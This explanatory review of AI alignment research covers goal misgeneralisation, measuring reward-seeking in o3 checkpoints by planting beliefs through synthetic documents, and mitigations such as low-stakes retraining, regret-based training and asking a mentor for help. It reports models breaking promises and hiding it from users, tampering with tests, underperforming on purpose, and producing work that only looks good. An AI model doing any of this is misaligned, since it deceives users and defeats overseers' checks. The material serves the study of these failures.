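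One test is to tell a model in its prompt that the grader rewards something other than what the user asked for, and sometimes this works. A user asked a late training checkpoint of o3, an OpenAI reasoning model from 2025, for a random odd number. A stray block of text mentioned a grader that rewarded even numbers, and the model answered 4. But capable models can recognise such prompts as tests. One model decided to side with users because it thought the real graders would reward that, so it appeared loyal to users while still trying to please a grader.

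The researchers therefore planted beliefs in models by fine-tuning them on synthetic documents, such as invented news articles, memos and academic papers. Some covered harmless matters of coding style, such as whether to build a Python list with a compact expression called a comprehension or with a longer for-loop, and whether to put text in single or double quotation marks. The documents described who preferred which style but never showed an AI following those preferences, because a model might then have copied the behaviour regardless of what anyone wanted.

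Planting one belief is not enough to show which goal a model has. A model that learns that graders like comprehensions might write them to please the grader, or because it infers that users like them too. This problem arose in early trials. The researchers had trained one model to please OpenAI's leadership, then gave it documents saying that EU law required comprehensions. The model reasoned that the leadership would endorse EU law, and wrote comprehensions.

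To avoid this, they planted two conflicting preferences at once and compared two copies of the model. One copy learned that the grader G prefers a feature f while another authority D, such as the developer, prefers the alternative. The other copy learned the reverse. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, a shorter account of the work, define the *grader gap* as

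$$R(G_f,D_{\neg f})-R(G_{\neg f},D_f)$$

where R is the share of a copy's answers that have the feature. If both copies always follow the grader, the gap is 100 percentage points. If both always follow the other authority, it is −100, and if the beliefs make no difference, it is zero.

Before averaging over several features, the researchers convert each rate R to log-odds, log(R/(1 − R)), because a plain difference between rates understates changes near 0% or 100%, where rates have little room to move. For instance, going from 98% to 99% roughly doubles the odds, while going from 50% to 60% raises them by half.

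In this experiment, the goals of following the grader and following the developer differ only in the models' beliefs, since the documents are false and both copies get the same tasks. That difference is enough to make a model that follows the grader write different code from one that follows the developer. So for premise 2 to hold, the goals have to agree in the world as the system believes it to be. The experiment is weaker evidence of how often systems form such beliefs by themselves, because the researchers put them there.

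### The grader gap over o3's training

Højmark and colleagues applied the method to four checkpoints from a training run for o3 that was meant to improve capabilities and included no safety training. They fine-tuned 36 copies of each checkpoint, one for each combination of three style features, two directions of belief and six pairs of authorities. The pairs were drawn from four authorities: the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional EU regulation. They gave the copies 14 sets of coding tasks. Ten of these sets involved an ethical conflict, such as whether to falsify a safety report, but the main measure was based only on the style of the code.

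On average across the 14 sets, the gap in the grader's favour grew between the earliest and latest checkpoints, whichever authority the researchers compared with the grader. The estimated probability that it had grown was 1.000, to three decimal places, for all three comparisons. The gaps between pairs of other authorities changed comparatively little, so it is unlikely that the later checkpoints had simply become more responsive to whatever their documents described.

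The trend was clear on short Python exercises, but on a set of longer programming exercises the estimated probability of an increase was only 60% to 81%, depending on the comparison. On one set of ethical dilemmas, the gap between the grader and users probably shrank. Højmark and colleagues do not know why the trend was uneven. The models may have been less inclined to seek reward on those tasks, or they may not have thought about the documents while doing them.

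That second possibility could also explain some of the overall trend, since the late checkpoint mentioned what it had learned from the documents more often in its written reasoning. The researchers checked this by keeping only answers in which the model correctly recalled a planted preference in its reasoning. The trend remained on average, but the check is weak because it kept at most 1.1% of the early checkpoint's answers on each of the ten added sets of tasks. Direct questions about the documents provide better evidence. All four checkpoints answered them about equally well, which suggests that they had all learned the beliefs.

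### Breaking a promise

Style is convenient to measure because it has no right answer, but for the same reason nobody would mind much if a model chose its quotation marks to please a grader. Højmark and colleagues therefore ran a version of the experiment about honesty. One copy of each checkpoint learned that the grader rewards finishing a task by any means, while OpenAI's leadership insists on honesty. The other copy learned that the grader rewards honesty and the leadership wants the task finished.

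In the test, a model needs a restricted tool to complete a coding task. A supervisor will give the model the access it needs only if it promises never to use that tool. The model can then finish the task only by breaking its promise.

| Checkpoint | Broke promise when it believed the grader rewards completion | Broke promise when it believed the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
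| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The odds of breaking the promise were about twice as high under the first belief as under the second for the early checkpoint, and nearly 70 times as high for the late one. A model that followed the leadership would instead have kept its promise more often under the first belief.

In one transcript that the researchers chose as an illustration, the late checkpoint recalled that the leadership treats any broken commitment as a failure. It then reasoned that the grader runs tests, which would fail unless it finished the task. It made the promise, used the tool anyway and did not tell the user. In a second test, about falsifying regulatory reports, the gap was again small for the early checkpoint and large for the late one.

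Before reading any documents, the late checkpoint had broken its promise about as often as it did when it believed that the grader rewards completion, so it may already have assumed this. If so, the belief that the grader rewards honesty changed its behaviour, and developers who saw it keep a promise would have learned mainly what it thought the grader wanted. The early checkpoint is harder to interpret because both sets of documents made it break far fewer promises. The researchers suspect that reading so much about honesty was enough to cause this.

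### Testing the test

Nobody knows the true goal of an o3 checkpoint, so Højmark and colleagues also tested the method on models whose goals they had some idea of. They trained one copy of gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, to please the grader, another to please users and a third to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the method identified the right authority for all three. On the other three sets of tasks, the model trained to please users favoured the grader slightly on average. The researchers attribute this to the model rather than the method, because gpt-oss-120b already favoured the grader before this training and this copy learned its role less thoroughly than the others. Their explanation is plausible, but it means that a change in the gap is easier to trust than its absolute size.

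Two models from Redwood Research provided a more independent check. Redwood had used reinforcement learning to train gpt-oss-120b and Moonshot's open model Kimi K2.5 on coding tasks where they could earn reward by tampering with the tests. For the choice between comprehensions and for-loops, this training raised the average gap in the grader's favour from 33 to 86 percentage points in gpt-oss-120b and from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5. Redwood's staff already had the impression that gpt-oss-120b had become the more reward-seeking of the two.

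The documents about coding style never mentioned tampering with tests, so a model that had learned only a few tricks would have had no particular reason to start following the grader's preferences about lists. The result suggests that training on reward hacking made gpt-oss-120b more inclined to satisfy the grader's preferences in general, at least when writing code.

The method has other limits. Højmark and colleagues studied a single training run of one model, mostly with short tasks. Each rate comes from one fine-tuned copy. When they repeated one setting five times, the results differed by at most about six percentage points, but the five repeats shared most of their documents. Fine-tuning could also change a model in ways unrelated to the intended belief, and the researchers did not compare the models before and after on a wide range of unrelated prompts. If a new model showed no gap,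 they could not be sure whether it was indifferent to graders or the documents had failed to instil the belief.

A model can also end up with a different belief from the one the experimenter tried to plant. *11 open empirical problems in reward seeking*, a follow-up by the same team, describes an attempt to teach Kimi K2.5 that it would lose abilities if it scored too highly on a test. The model sometimes concluded that it had already lost them, and did badly on purpose because it thought it was no longer clever enough to do well.

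Most importantly for premise 2, the results don't show why a model follows the grader. It could want approval for its own sake or as a way to protect some other goal. According to the follow-up, the first is more likely for current models, but the experiments fit both. It suggests testing this by changing a model's beliefs about whether graders have any power over its long-term goals. Once the model believed they had none, it should stop trying to please the grader if it wanted approval only as a means, and keep trying if it wanted approval for its own sake.

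### What a model learns from hacking

Reward hacking raises a similar question about motives. A model that tampers with a test may be trying to satisfy the grader, may have learned a trick that usually works, or may have come to see itself as the sort of AI that breaks rules. The tampering looks the same in each case. Researchers look for the differences in situations unlike the training, so this evidence bears on premise 2 less directly than the planted beliefs do. It shows whether the same conduct in training can leave models with different dispositions.

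In 2025 Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported that models that learned similar hacks generalised differently depending on how the training prompt had framed hacking. Models that learned to hack Anthropic's own coding environments also misbehaved in tests unrelated to coding. This effect was weaker when the prompt presented hacking as acceptable, a technique called inoculation prompting.

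*11 open empirical problems in reward seeking* suggests that if a model thinks its developers disapprove of a hack, rewarding the hack also rewards ignoring their wishes. If the prompt says the developers want the hack, the model can earn the same reward without ignoring them. The two framings would then teach the model different things even when its actions are the same, because its beliefs about those actions differ.

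In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom at the UK AI Security Institute tried to reproduce the main result with four open models and coding tasks that had three known loopholes. One loophole was to end the program before the tests could run, while reporting success. The models learned to hack in most runs, but broader misbehaviour was inconsistent. Olmo 7B, a small model and one of the most misaligned, misbehaved in 65% of cases on a test called Frame Colleague, but in no more than about 6% on three others.

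Golechha and colleagues tried to reproduce the effect of framing, but their results were inconclusive. A prompt that asked the models to hack produced the highest average rate of misbehaviour, which seems to contradict Anthropic's result. When a reader raised this, the researchers agreed that the low rates and wide error bars made it hard to conclude much.

Golechha and colleagues also found an unplanned difference between runs that penalised a model for moving too far from its original behaviour and runs that didn't. Models trained with a high penalty still learned to hack, but more often wrote reasoning that described an honest attempt at the problem. Models trained without the penalty reasoned openly about the hack and showed more broad misbehaviour. The researchers suggest that the models that hacked without mentioning it may have been relying more on memorised tricks. If so, the same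 hack changed a model less when the model had memorised it than when the model reasoned about it.

Another experiment in 2026 points towards habits. Researchers trained gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2.5 to hack varied coding tasks using reinforcement learning alone, without first describing the hacks in documents or prompts. Both models hacked often, and gpt-oss-120b frequently wrote "let's cheat" before doing so. Yet both scored close to zero on six tests of broader misalignment, including sabotage and cooperation with malicious people, except that Kimi K2.5 sometimes misbehaved on one test, as it had before the training.

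The models did hack new coding tasks, especially ones that resembled the training. Elsewhere they often tried their first idea and then gave up, even when a little searching would have revealed a way to cheat. The researchers concluded that the models had mostly learned a set of tricks and a mild inclination to use them. The jump from 33 to 86 points for Redwood's version of gpt-oss-120b suggests a stronger change. Both findings can be right, since a model may follow a grader's preferences closely when it knows them but make little effort to discover them.

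Framing made no clear difference in this experiment either. The researchers took models that already hacked and added a prompt that called hacking unsafe and completely unacceptable. If being rewarded for disobedience teaches a model to disobey in general, its behaviour elsewhere should have worsened. The hacking fell briefly and then returned, and the scores for broader misalignment hardly changed.

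This is only weak evidence against the Anthropic result. The extra training lasted only about 50 steps, and almost all the tasks were software engineering. The models' written reasoning also never mentioned the warning. If they had learned to ignore the prompt altogether, the warning would not have changed what they believed about the hacks, and training on the hacks would have taught them nothing new.

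## What an undetected difference costs and how to reduce it

Premise 3 is that identical behaviour has identical consequences for safety. This is hard to dispute if "consequences" means harm that actually occurs. If a parcel-seeker and a sensor-seeker deliver the same parcels to the same doors until their owners scrap them, neither has done any harm that the other didn't.

The designers have to decide whether to deploy a robot before they know what situations it will face, so an undetected difference in its goal is a risk even if it never causes harm. Suppose they think the robot is equally likely to be a parcel-seeker or a sensor-seeker, and that there is a 2% chance it will one day be able to fake deliveries. If it can, and it is a sensor-seeker, they will lose £1 million. Their expected loss is £10,000. If they could replace a sensor-seeker cheaply, a reliable test of the robot's goal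 would be well worth £3,000, even though there is a 99% chance that the robot would do no harm without it.

The 2% should be zero if the designers can know in advance that the goals will never separate, as the rules of tic-tac-toe allow. Premise 3 then holds for risk as well as for harm. A defender could reply that the argument concerns goals that never separate, so the 2% should be zero anyway. But the designers could usually be sure that the goals never separated only after the robot had been retired, which is too late to help them decide.

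### Trust based on the wrong goal

People also treat a good record as evidence of what a system wants, so they give it more authority. After five years of successful deliveries, the robot's owners might let it approve its own delivery records. That would be harmless with a parcel-seeker, but a sensor-seeker could use it to fake deliveries. Strictly speaking, this is a failure of premise 1, because the new job is part of deployment. But the owners themselves created the case where the two goals lead to different behavior, because they believed something about the robot's goal that its record could not support.

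If developers train a new robot only on the old one's delivery logs, the old robot's goal doesn't affect what the new one learns, because the logs would be identical under either goal. They contain no case where the two goals call for different actions, so the new robot could learn the proxy goal even if the old one had the intended goal. If the developers instead copy the old robot's network and train it further, the new robot starts with whichever goal the old one had.

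Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* describes a similar danger with AI systems that do research. Suppose a model's goal is to do well only in ways its developers might check. On a task with a clear test, such as making a program run faster, it does much the same work as a model whose goal is to do the task well. A lot of AI safety research has no such test, so the first model may produce work that only looks good. If the developers can't tell this work from good work, they won't detect that the goals now lead to different behavior, and they may become confident in a safety plan that would fail.

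The essay calls its analysis speculative and acknowledges that models might do such tasks poorly for other reasons, such as a lack of useful training feedback. It also warns developers that a model's motives may change during deployment. For example, one copy might adopt an ambitious goal while working on an ambitious task, then pass that goal to other copies through shared memory.

Knowing a model's motive would help developers choose a response. Redwood Research suggests that developers could redirect a model that wants reward by honestly telling it what they will reward, perhaps with no further training. A model that wants long-term power might comply only until it had a better opportunity to gain power.

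### Up to 300 cases in ten million

How much harm an undetected difference does depends on how often the goals lead to different behavior and how serious the results are each time. If 100,000 independent test episodes include no such case, the rule of three gives an approximate 95% upper bound of 0.00003 on the probability of one per episode. If deployment is like testing, ten million episodes could therefore include up to 300 such cases.

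If each case means a lost parcel that costs £20 to replace, the total loss is at most about £6,000, or well under a penny per episode. Few designers would delay a useful robot to avoid a loss that small.

The same bound is useless if a single case could do irreversible harm. At a rate of 0.00003, the chance of getting through ten million episodes without a case is practically zero. To keep the chance of even one case below 5%, the rate would have to be no more than about five in a billion. To establish that by the rule of three, testers would need about 600 million clean episodes, 60 times the number in the deployment.

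### When every mistake is small

A mistake that does little harm also gives developers a chance to correct the system before it makes many more. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano built an argument on this in *Low stakes alignment* (2021). He calls a situation low-stakes if people care very little about any small number of decisions and care only about average behaviour over periods much longer than it takes to gather new data and retrain the system.

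Developers in such a situation can train the system on cases where the two goals differ as they arise, so they don't have to anticipate them. If a sensor-seeker starts faking deliveries, the engineers mark those deliveries as failures and retrain it, losing a few parcels in the meantime. The goal it originally learned hardly matters, even though the two goals did lead to different behavior.

The formal version considers a system that makes T decisions. For each possible output at a given step, Christiano asks how much value to expect if the system gives that output and then behaves as intended at every later step. Let ρ be the largest possible difference in value between two outputs at the same step. Let k be the delay before retraining takes effect, so that the system can learn from everything up to step t before it acts at step t + k. The aim is for the system's total value to fall short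 of an aligned system's by no more than

$$O(\rho k\sqrt{T})$$

where O means "at most some constant times". To get a sense of scale, take that constant to be 1, let the worst decision cost £1, and let retraining take effect after 100 decisions.

| Decisions (T) | Bound on total loss | Bound on loss per decision |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | £10,000 | £1 |
| 1,000,000 | £100,000 | 10p |
| 100,000,000 | £1,000,000 | 1p |

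The bound in the first row is no better than assuming every decision goes as badly as possible. After that, the average loss shrinks towards zero as the system keeps working. But the bound is proportional to ρ, so if one decision could cost £1 billion, the bound after 100 million decisions would still be £10 million per decision.

The derivation splits the total loss into a separate loss for each decision. Suppose that behaving as intended throughout would be worth 100. If only the first decision is bad, the value falls to 98, and if the third is bad too, it falls to 97. The total loss of 3 is the sum of the two decisions' losses, 2 and 1. Each decision's loss includes any later damage it causes, but not the damage from later bad decisions.

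Keeping such a sum small is a standard problem in online learning, the study of systems that learn while they act. Gradient descent, the usual way of training neural networks, keeps the sum to the order of √T if the error function is convex (roughly, bowl-shaped). Neural networks' error functions are not convex, so there is no proof for them. Christiano still expects a similar result, as long as training can find an aligned model about as easily as an unaligned one.

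The argument depends on fast retraining, but k counts decisions, not days. A fleet of 10,000 robots that each make one decision a minute makes 14.4 million decisions a day. If they all share a flaw, it could affect millions of decisions even if engineers retrain them overnight. Detection also takes time, and Shah and colleagues point out that developers who detect goal misgeneralisation still have to work out how to change or retrain the model to prevent it.

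The feedback must also be right. If the engineers grade the robot by its sensor readings, retraining rewards the fake deliveries. The model that learned to predict an engineer's verdict on code has the same problem, because that engineer's further verdicts never show it to be wrong. Christiano does not claim to have solved this. He uses the low-stakes case so that researchers can work separately on the problem of finding a good objective.

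Declaring the low-stakes problem solved seems premature, although a later review posted with the essay argues that existing techniques are already good enough to do so. The coding agents that passed nearly all their visible tests while failing hidden ones had plenty of quick feedback, but it covered only part of what their users wanted.

The last assumption is that no small set of decisions is catastrophic. The argument therefore doesn't cover systems that can quickly corrupt their own training or take resources from people, such as the agent that puts a sheet of paper in front of its camera. It is also unreliable for a system that behaves well while the stakes are low and waits for a valuable opportunity to misbehave. Retraining can correct only the mistakes that appear, and such a system would make none until it was too late for retraining to prevent the harm.

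Small decisions may add up to a disaster. Christiano imagines a world with so many safeguards that any big change has to happen in tiny steps over thousands of days. If people can't understand what the AI systems are doing, the situation could still deteriorate without anyone correcting it.

### Moving the coin on purpose

When the stakes are too high to learn from mistakes in deployment, designers can try to separate the goals beforehand, using cases where the goals call for different actions. Testing a system on such cases can reveal which goal it has, as experiments did for graders and developers by planting opposite beliefs in language models. Training on such cases can also change the goal.

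Langosco and colleagues trained several CoinRun agents, varying how often the coin was placed at random. Random placement in just 2% of training levels greatly improved the agents' behaviour on levels where the coin could be anywhere, and larger shares improved it further. The effect of the 2% share is surprisingly large, given how little training penalized always running right. An agent that did so would have missed at most 2% of the coins in training, and in practice fewer, since it would have run into some by accident.

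Their maze experiment was less encouraging. The researchers placed the cheese at random within a region in the upper right corner and varied the region's size. The agents kept using the corner as a guide until the region was quite large. With smaller regions, heading for the corner still brought them close to the cheese, so those levels did little to distinguish the goals.

Designers would like to know how many separating levels are enough. Abdel Sadek and colleagues proved two theorems that explain why the answer depends on the training method. Both use regret, the difference between the best achievable return in a level θ and the return that a policy π gets:

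$$G^R(\pi;\theta)=\max_{\pi'}V^R(\pi';\theta)-V^R(\pi;\theta)$$

The first theorem is the earlier result that ordinary training, on a fixed mix of levels, can accept a policy that pursues the proxy if the share of distinguishing levels, α, is no greater than the training tolerance, ε. It also shows how large the loss in deployment can be. If distinguishing levels make up a share β of the levels in deployment, and the policy can lose more than C on each, its average loss can exceed βC. For example, returns might run from 0 to 1, with α and ε both at 1%, β at 100% and C at 0.9. A policy that earned 99% of the available return in training could then lose more than 90% of the available return in deployment.

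The second theorem concerns a training method that minimises regret on the worst possible mix of levels:

$$\min_{\pi}\max_{\Lambda}G^R(\pi;\Lambda)$$

Here Λ is a mix of levels chosen by an adversary, a second program that tries to maximize the policy's regret. If a mouse runs to the corner regardless of where the cheese is, the adversary puts it in mazes with the cheese elsewhere. By the theorem, any policy whose worst-case regret is within ε of the lowest possible is also within ε of the best average return in deployment, whatever mix of levels deployment contains. The proof is short if the policy can see the whole level. One policy could then act optimally in every level, so the lowest possible worst-case regret is zero. A policy with regret of at most ε on the worst mix also has regret of at most ε on every other mix. If the policy can see only part of the level, the guarantee is somewhat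 weaker.

The designers don't need to know what the proxy is, which is an advantage over moving the coin by hand. But they must be able to train in levels where the goals lead to different behavior, and the reward must be correct in those levels.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested both approaches in three small mazes, varying the share of separating levels from one in 100,000 to one in ten.

| Maze | Intended goal | Proxy goal | Separating levels that ordinary training needed |
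|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the corner | Reach the cheese | Reach the top-left corner | About 10% |
| Cheese on a dish | Reach the cheese | Reach the dish | About 1% |
| Keys and chests | Open chests | Collect keys | About 10% |

The researchers compared ordinary training with two methods based on regret. One kept a store of the levels with the highest estimated regret and trained the mouse on them repeatedly. The other, called ACCEL, also created new levels by making small random edits to stored ones. In the first maze, every regret-based method learned the intended goal when only 1% of levels distinguished the goals, and some learned it with even fewer.

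The results depended heavily on how accurately the adversary estimated regret. When it used a program that solved each maze exactly, the mouse trained with ACCEL learned the intended goal in all three mazes at every nonzero share the researchers tried. Real tasks rarely come with such a program. The practical alternative was to compare the mouse's current return in a level with the best it had ever achieved there. In the keys and chests maze, the mouse seldom did well by chance in levels with few chests, so this estimate understated its regret, and ACCEL did worse than ordinary training.

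Replaying stored levels cannot help if none of them separates the goals. In the main experiments, ACCEL could not help either, because its edits never changed whether a level separated the goals. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues allowed edits that could turn an ordinary level into a separating one, ACCEL could prevent goal misgeneralisation even when it started with no separating levels. So goal misgeneralisation can be prevented even when the original data never separates the goals, if a person or program can build a new case that does and score it correctly.

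For the code-checking model, developers could insert subtle bugs that the engineer would probably miss. Those examples would separate "the code is correct" from "the engineer would approve it", but they would cover only the kinds of bug the developers thought to insert.

### When the rewards never separate the goals

Sometimes the designers can't score a case where the candidate goals lead to different behavior, or can't build one before deployment. *CoinRun* addresses a version of this problem in which the agent receives rewards only on levels with the coin at the right-hand end. After the usual training, Armstrong and colleagues let their agent explore 50 levels with the coin in random places. The agent received no reward there, but it recorded the first 50 steps of each level. The Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation (ACE) compared these records with the training data and produced two hypotheses,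 that the reward came from getting the coin or that it came from going right.

The agent could then try to satisfy both hypotheses at once, or it could show a person one image of success under each and ask which was right. The person's answer is a single bit of information. The researchers tested the resulting agents on 50,000 new levels.

| Agent | Share of levels in which it got the coin |
|---|---|
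| Simple rule that keeps moving right | 55.50% |
| Standard trained agent | 59.13% |
| ACE agent pursuing both hypotheses | 65.42% |
| ACE agent after one human choice | 71.70% |

The last agent went back for coins that the standard agent left behind, so its goal seems to have changed. But it also trained for 100,000 extra steps on levels with moved coins, using its own estimate of the reward, so some of the improvement may come from that practice. It still missed the coin in more than a quarter of levels.

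ACE doesn't need rewards that separate the goals, but it does need situations that separate them. *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement* (Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues, 2025) makes this requirement explicit in a newer version for image and text classifiers. The method trains two or more classifiers together, all of which must fit the labelled examples. It then finds the unlabelled examples on which the classifiers disagree most and trains them to disagree more confidently on those. If the method works, each classifier tracks a different concept, and a few labels are enough to choose between them.

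The user must set a minimum for how often the concepts disagree in the unlabelled data. Across six datasets, a version with this minimum set at 10% beat the other methods when the true rate was 10%. A version set at 50% did best when the true rate was 50% or more, but did poorly when the rate was lower. An earlier method from *Diversify and Disambiguate* (2022) also performed best when the concepts disagreed about half the time. If the concepts never disagree in the unlabelled data, methods of this kind cannot use that data to tell them apart.

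Researchers can also sometimes find the unwanted concept inside a language model. *Steering Out-of-Distribution Generalization with Concept Ablation Fine-Tuning* describes a method that identifies the patterns of internal activity that correspond to the concept and removes them during fine-tuning, so the model has to learn the task some other way. In one test, a model had to choose a pronoun by grammar, but all the training examples also linked gender to profession. After ordinary fine-tuning, the model followed this link and chose wrongly when the researchers reversed it. Across this and a second multiple-choice task, removing the unwanted concept raised accuracy from near zero to near 100% in some settings.

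This method can work without any separating cases, labelled or unlabelled. But somebody has to recognise the unwanted concept, and the interpretability tools have to isolate it. The method failed on a task that required telling apart two related grammatical concepts. The model could also learn the same concept in another way, or learn a different proxy that nobody thought to remove. And the researchers needed data with the correlation reversed to confirm that the method had worked.

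### Asking for help

If designers cannot prepare a system for every situation, they could train it to ask for help when it meets an unfamiliar one. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) studies when this can prevent irreparable harm. The paper points out that most learning algorithms with formal guarantees essentially try every behaviour and keep what works, which is acceptable only if every mistake is recoverable.

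Their agent tries to maximise its chance of avoiding catastrophe altogether. That chance is the product of its chances at each step, whereas standard theory adds up the rewards. If an agent has a 99.99% chance of avoiding catastrophe at each of 10,000 steps, those chances add up to 9,999 out of a possible 10,000, but its chance of getting through all the steps is only 37%. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) also considers the sum, which can represent the total amount of irreversible damage rather than the chance of a single disaster. For both the product and the sum, the total loss has to approach zero as the number of steps grows, not just the average loss.

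The agent can ask a mentor what to do. Plaut and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, an agent either asks constantly or is almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even if the mentor could always avoid one. They also describe an algorithm that does much better if the mentor follows a rule simple enough to learn under standard conditions. As the number of steps grows, both the total gap between the agent and the mentor and the rate of asking shrink towards zero.

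This result requires local generalisation, which means that if the mentor's action was safe in one situation, it must be nearly as safe in similar ones. Whether that holds depends on what counts as similar. Two CoinRun levels that differ only in the coin's position need different actions, so a measure of similarity that ignored the coin would fail the requirement.

Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, found such a problem in practice. They trained one agent on ordinary CoinRun levels and another on levels with moved coins, and let the first ask the second which move to make. With the simplest methods, the agent asked whenever it was unsure which action to take. These methods all helped, even when the agent asked very rarely, but it mostly asked at the right-hand wall, after it had passed the coin.

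Trinh and colleagues then tried a program that detects unusual observations. It did better with the agent's internal representation of the screen than with the raw image. But asking for help at random moments worked about as well as the better version, and significantly better than asking when the agent was unsure. They suspect random requests helped because many came early in the level, before the agent had missed the coin.

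To find out what a better method could achieve, the researchers trained two programs on the moved-coin levels themselves to decide when the agent should ask for help. With the program that received the raw image, the agent asked 11.4% of the time when the coin was visible and never when it wasn't. With the program that received only the agent's internal representation, the agent asked 6.1% of the time when the coin was visible and 13.4% when it wasn't, often near ledges, where it might otherwise jump over a coin.

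The difference suggests that the agent barely represented the coin, which it had never needed to detect in training. A human supervisor who relied on this agent to report a misplaced coin would usually get the report too late. Random checks avoid that problem because their timing does not depend on what the agent detects, but they use the supervisor's time on many levels where nothing is wrong.
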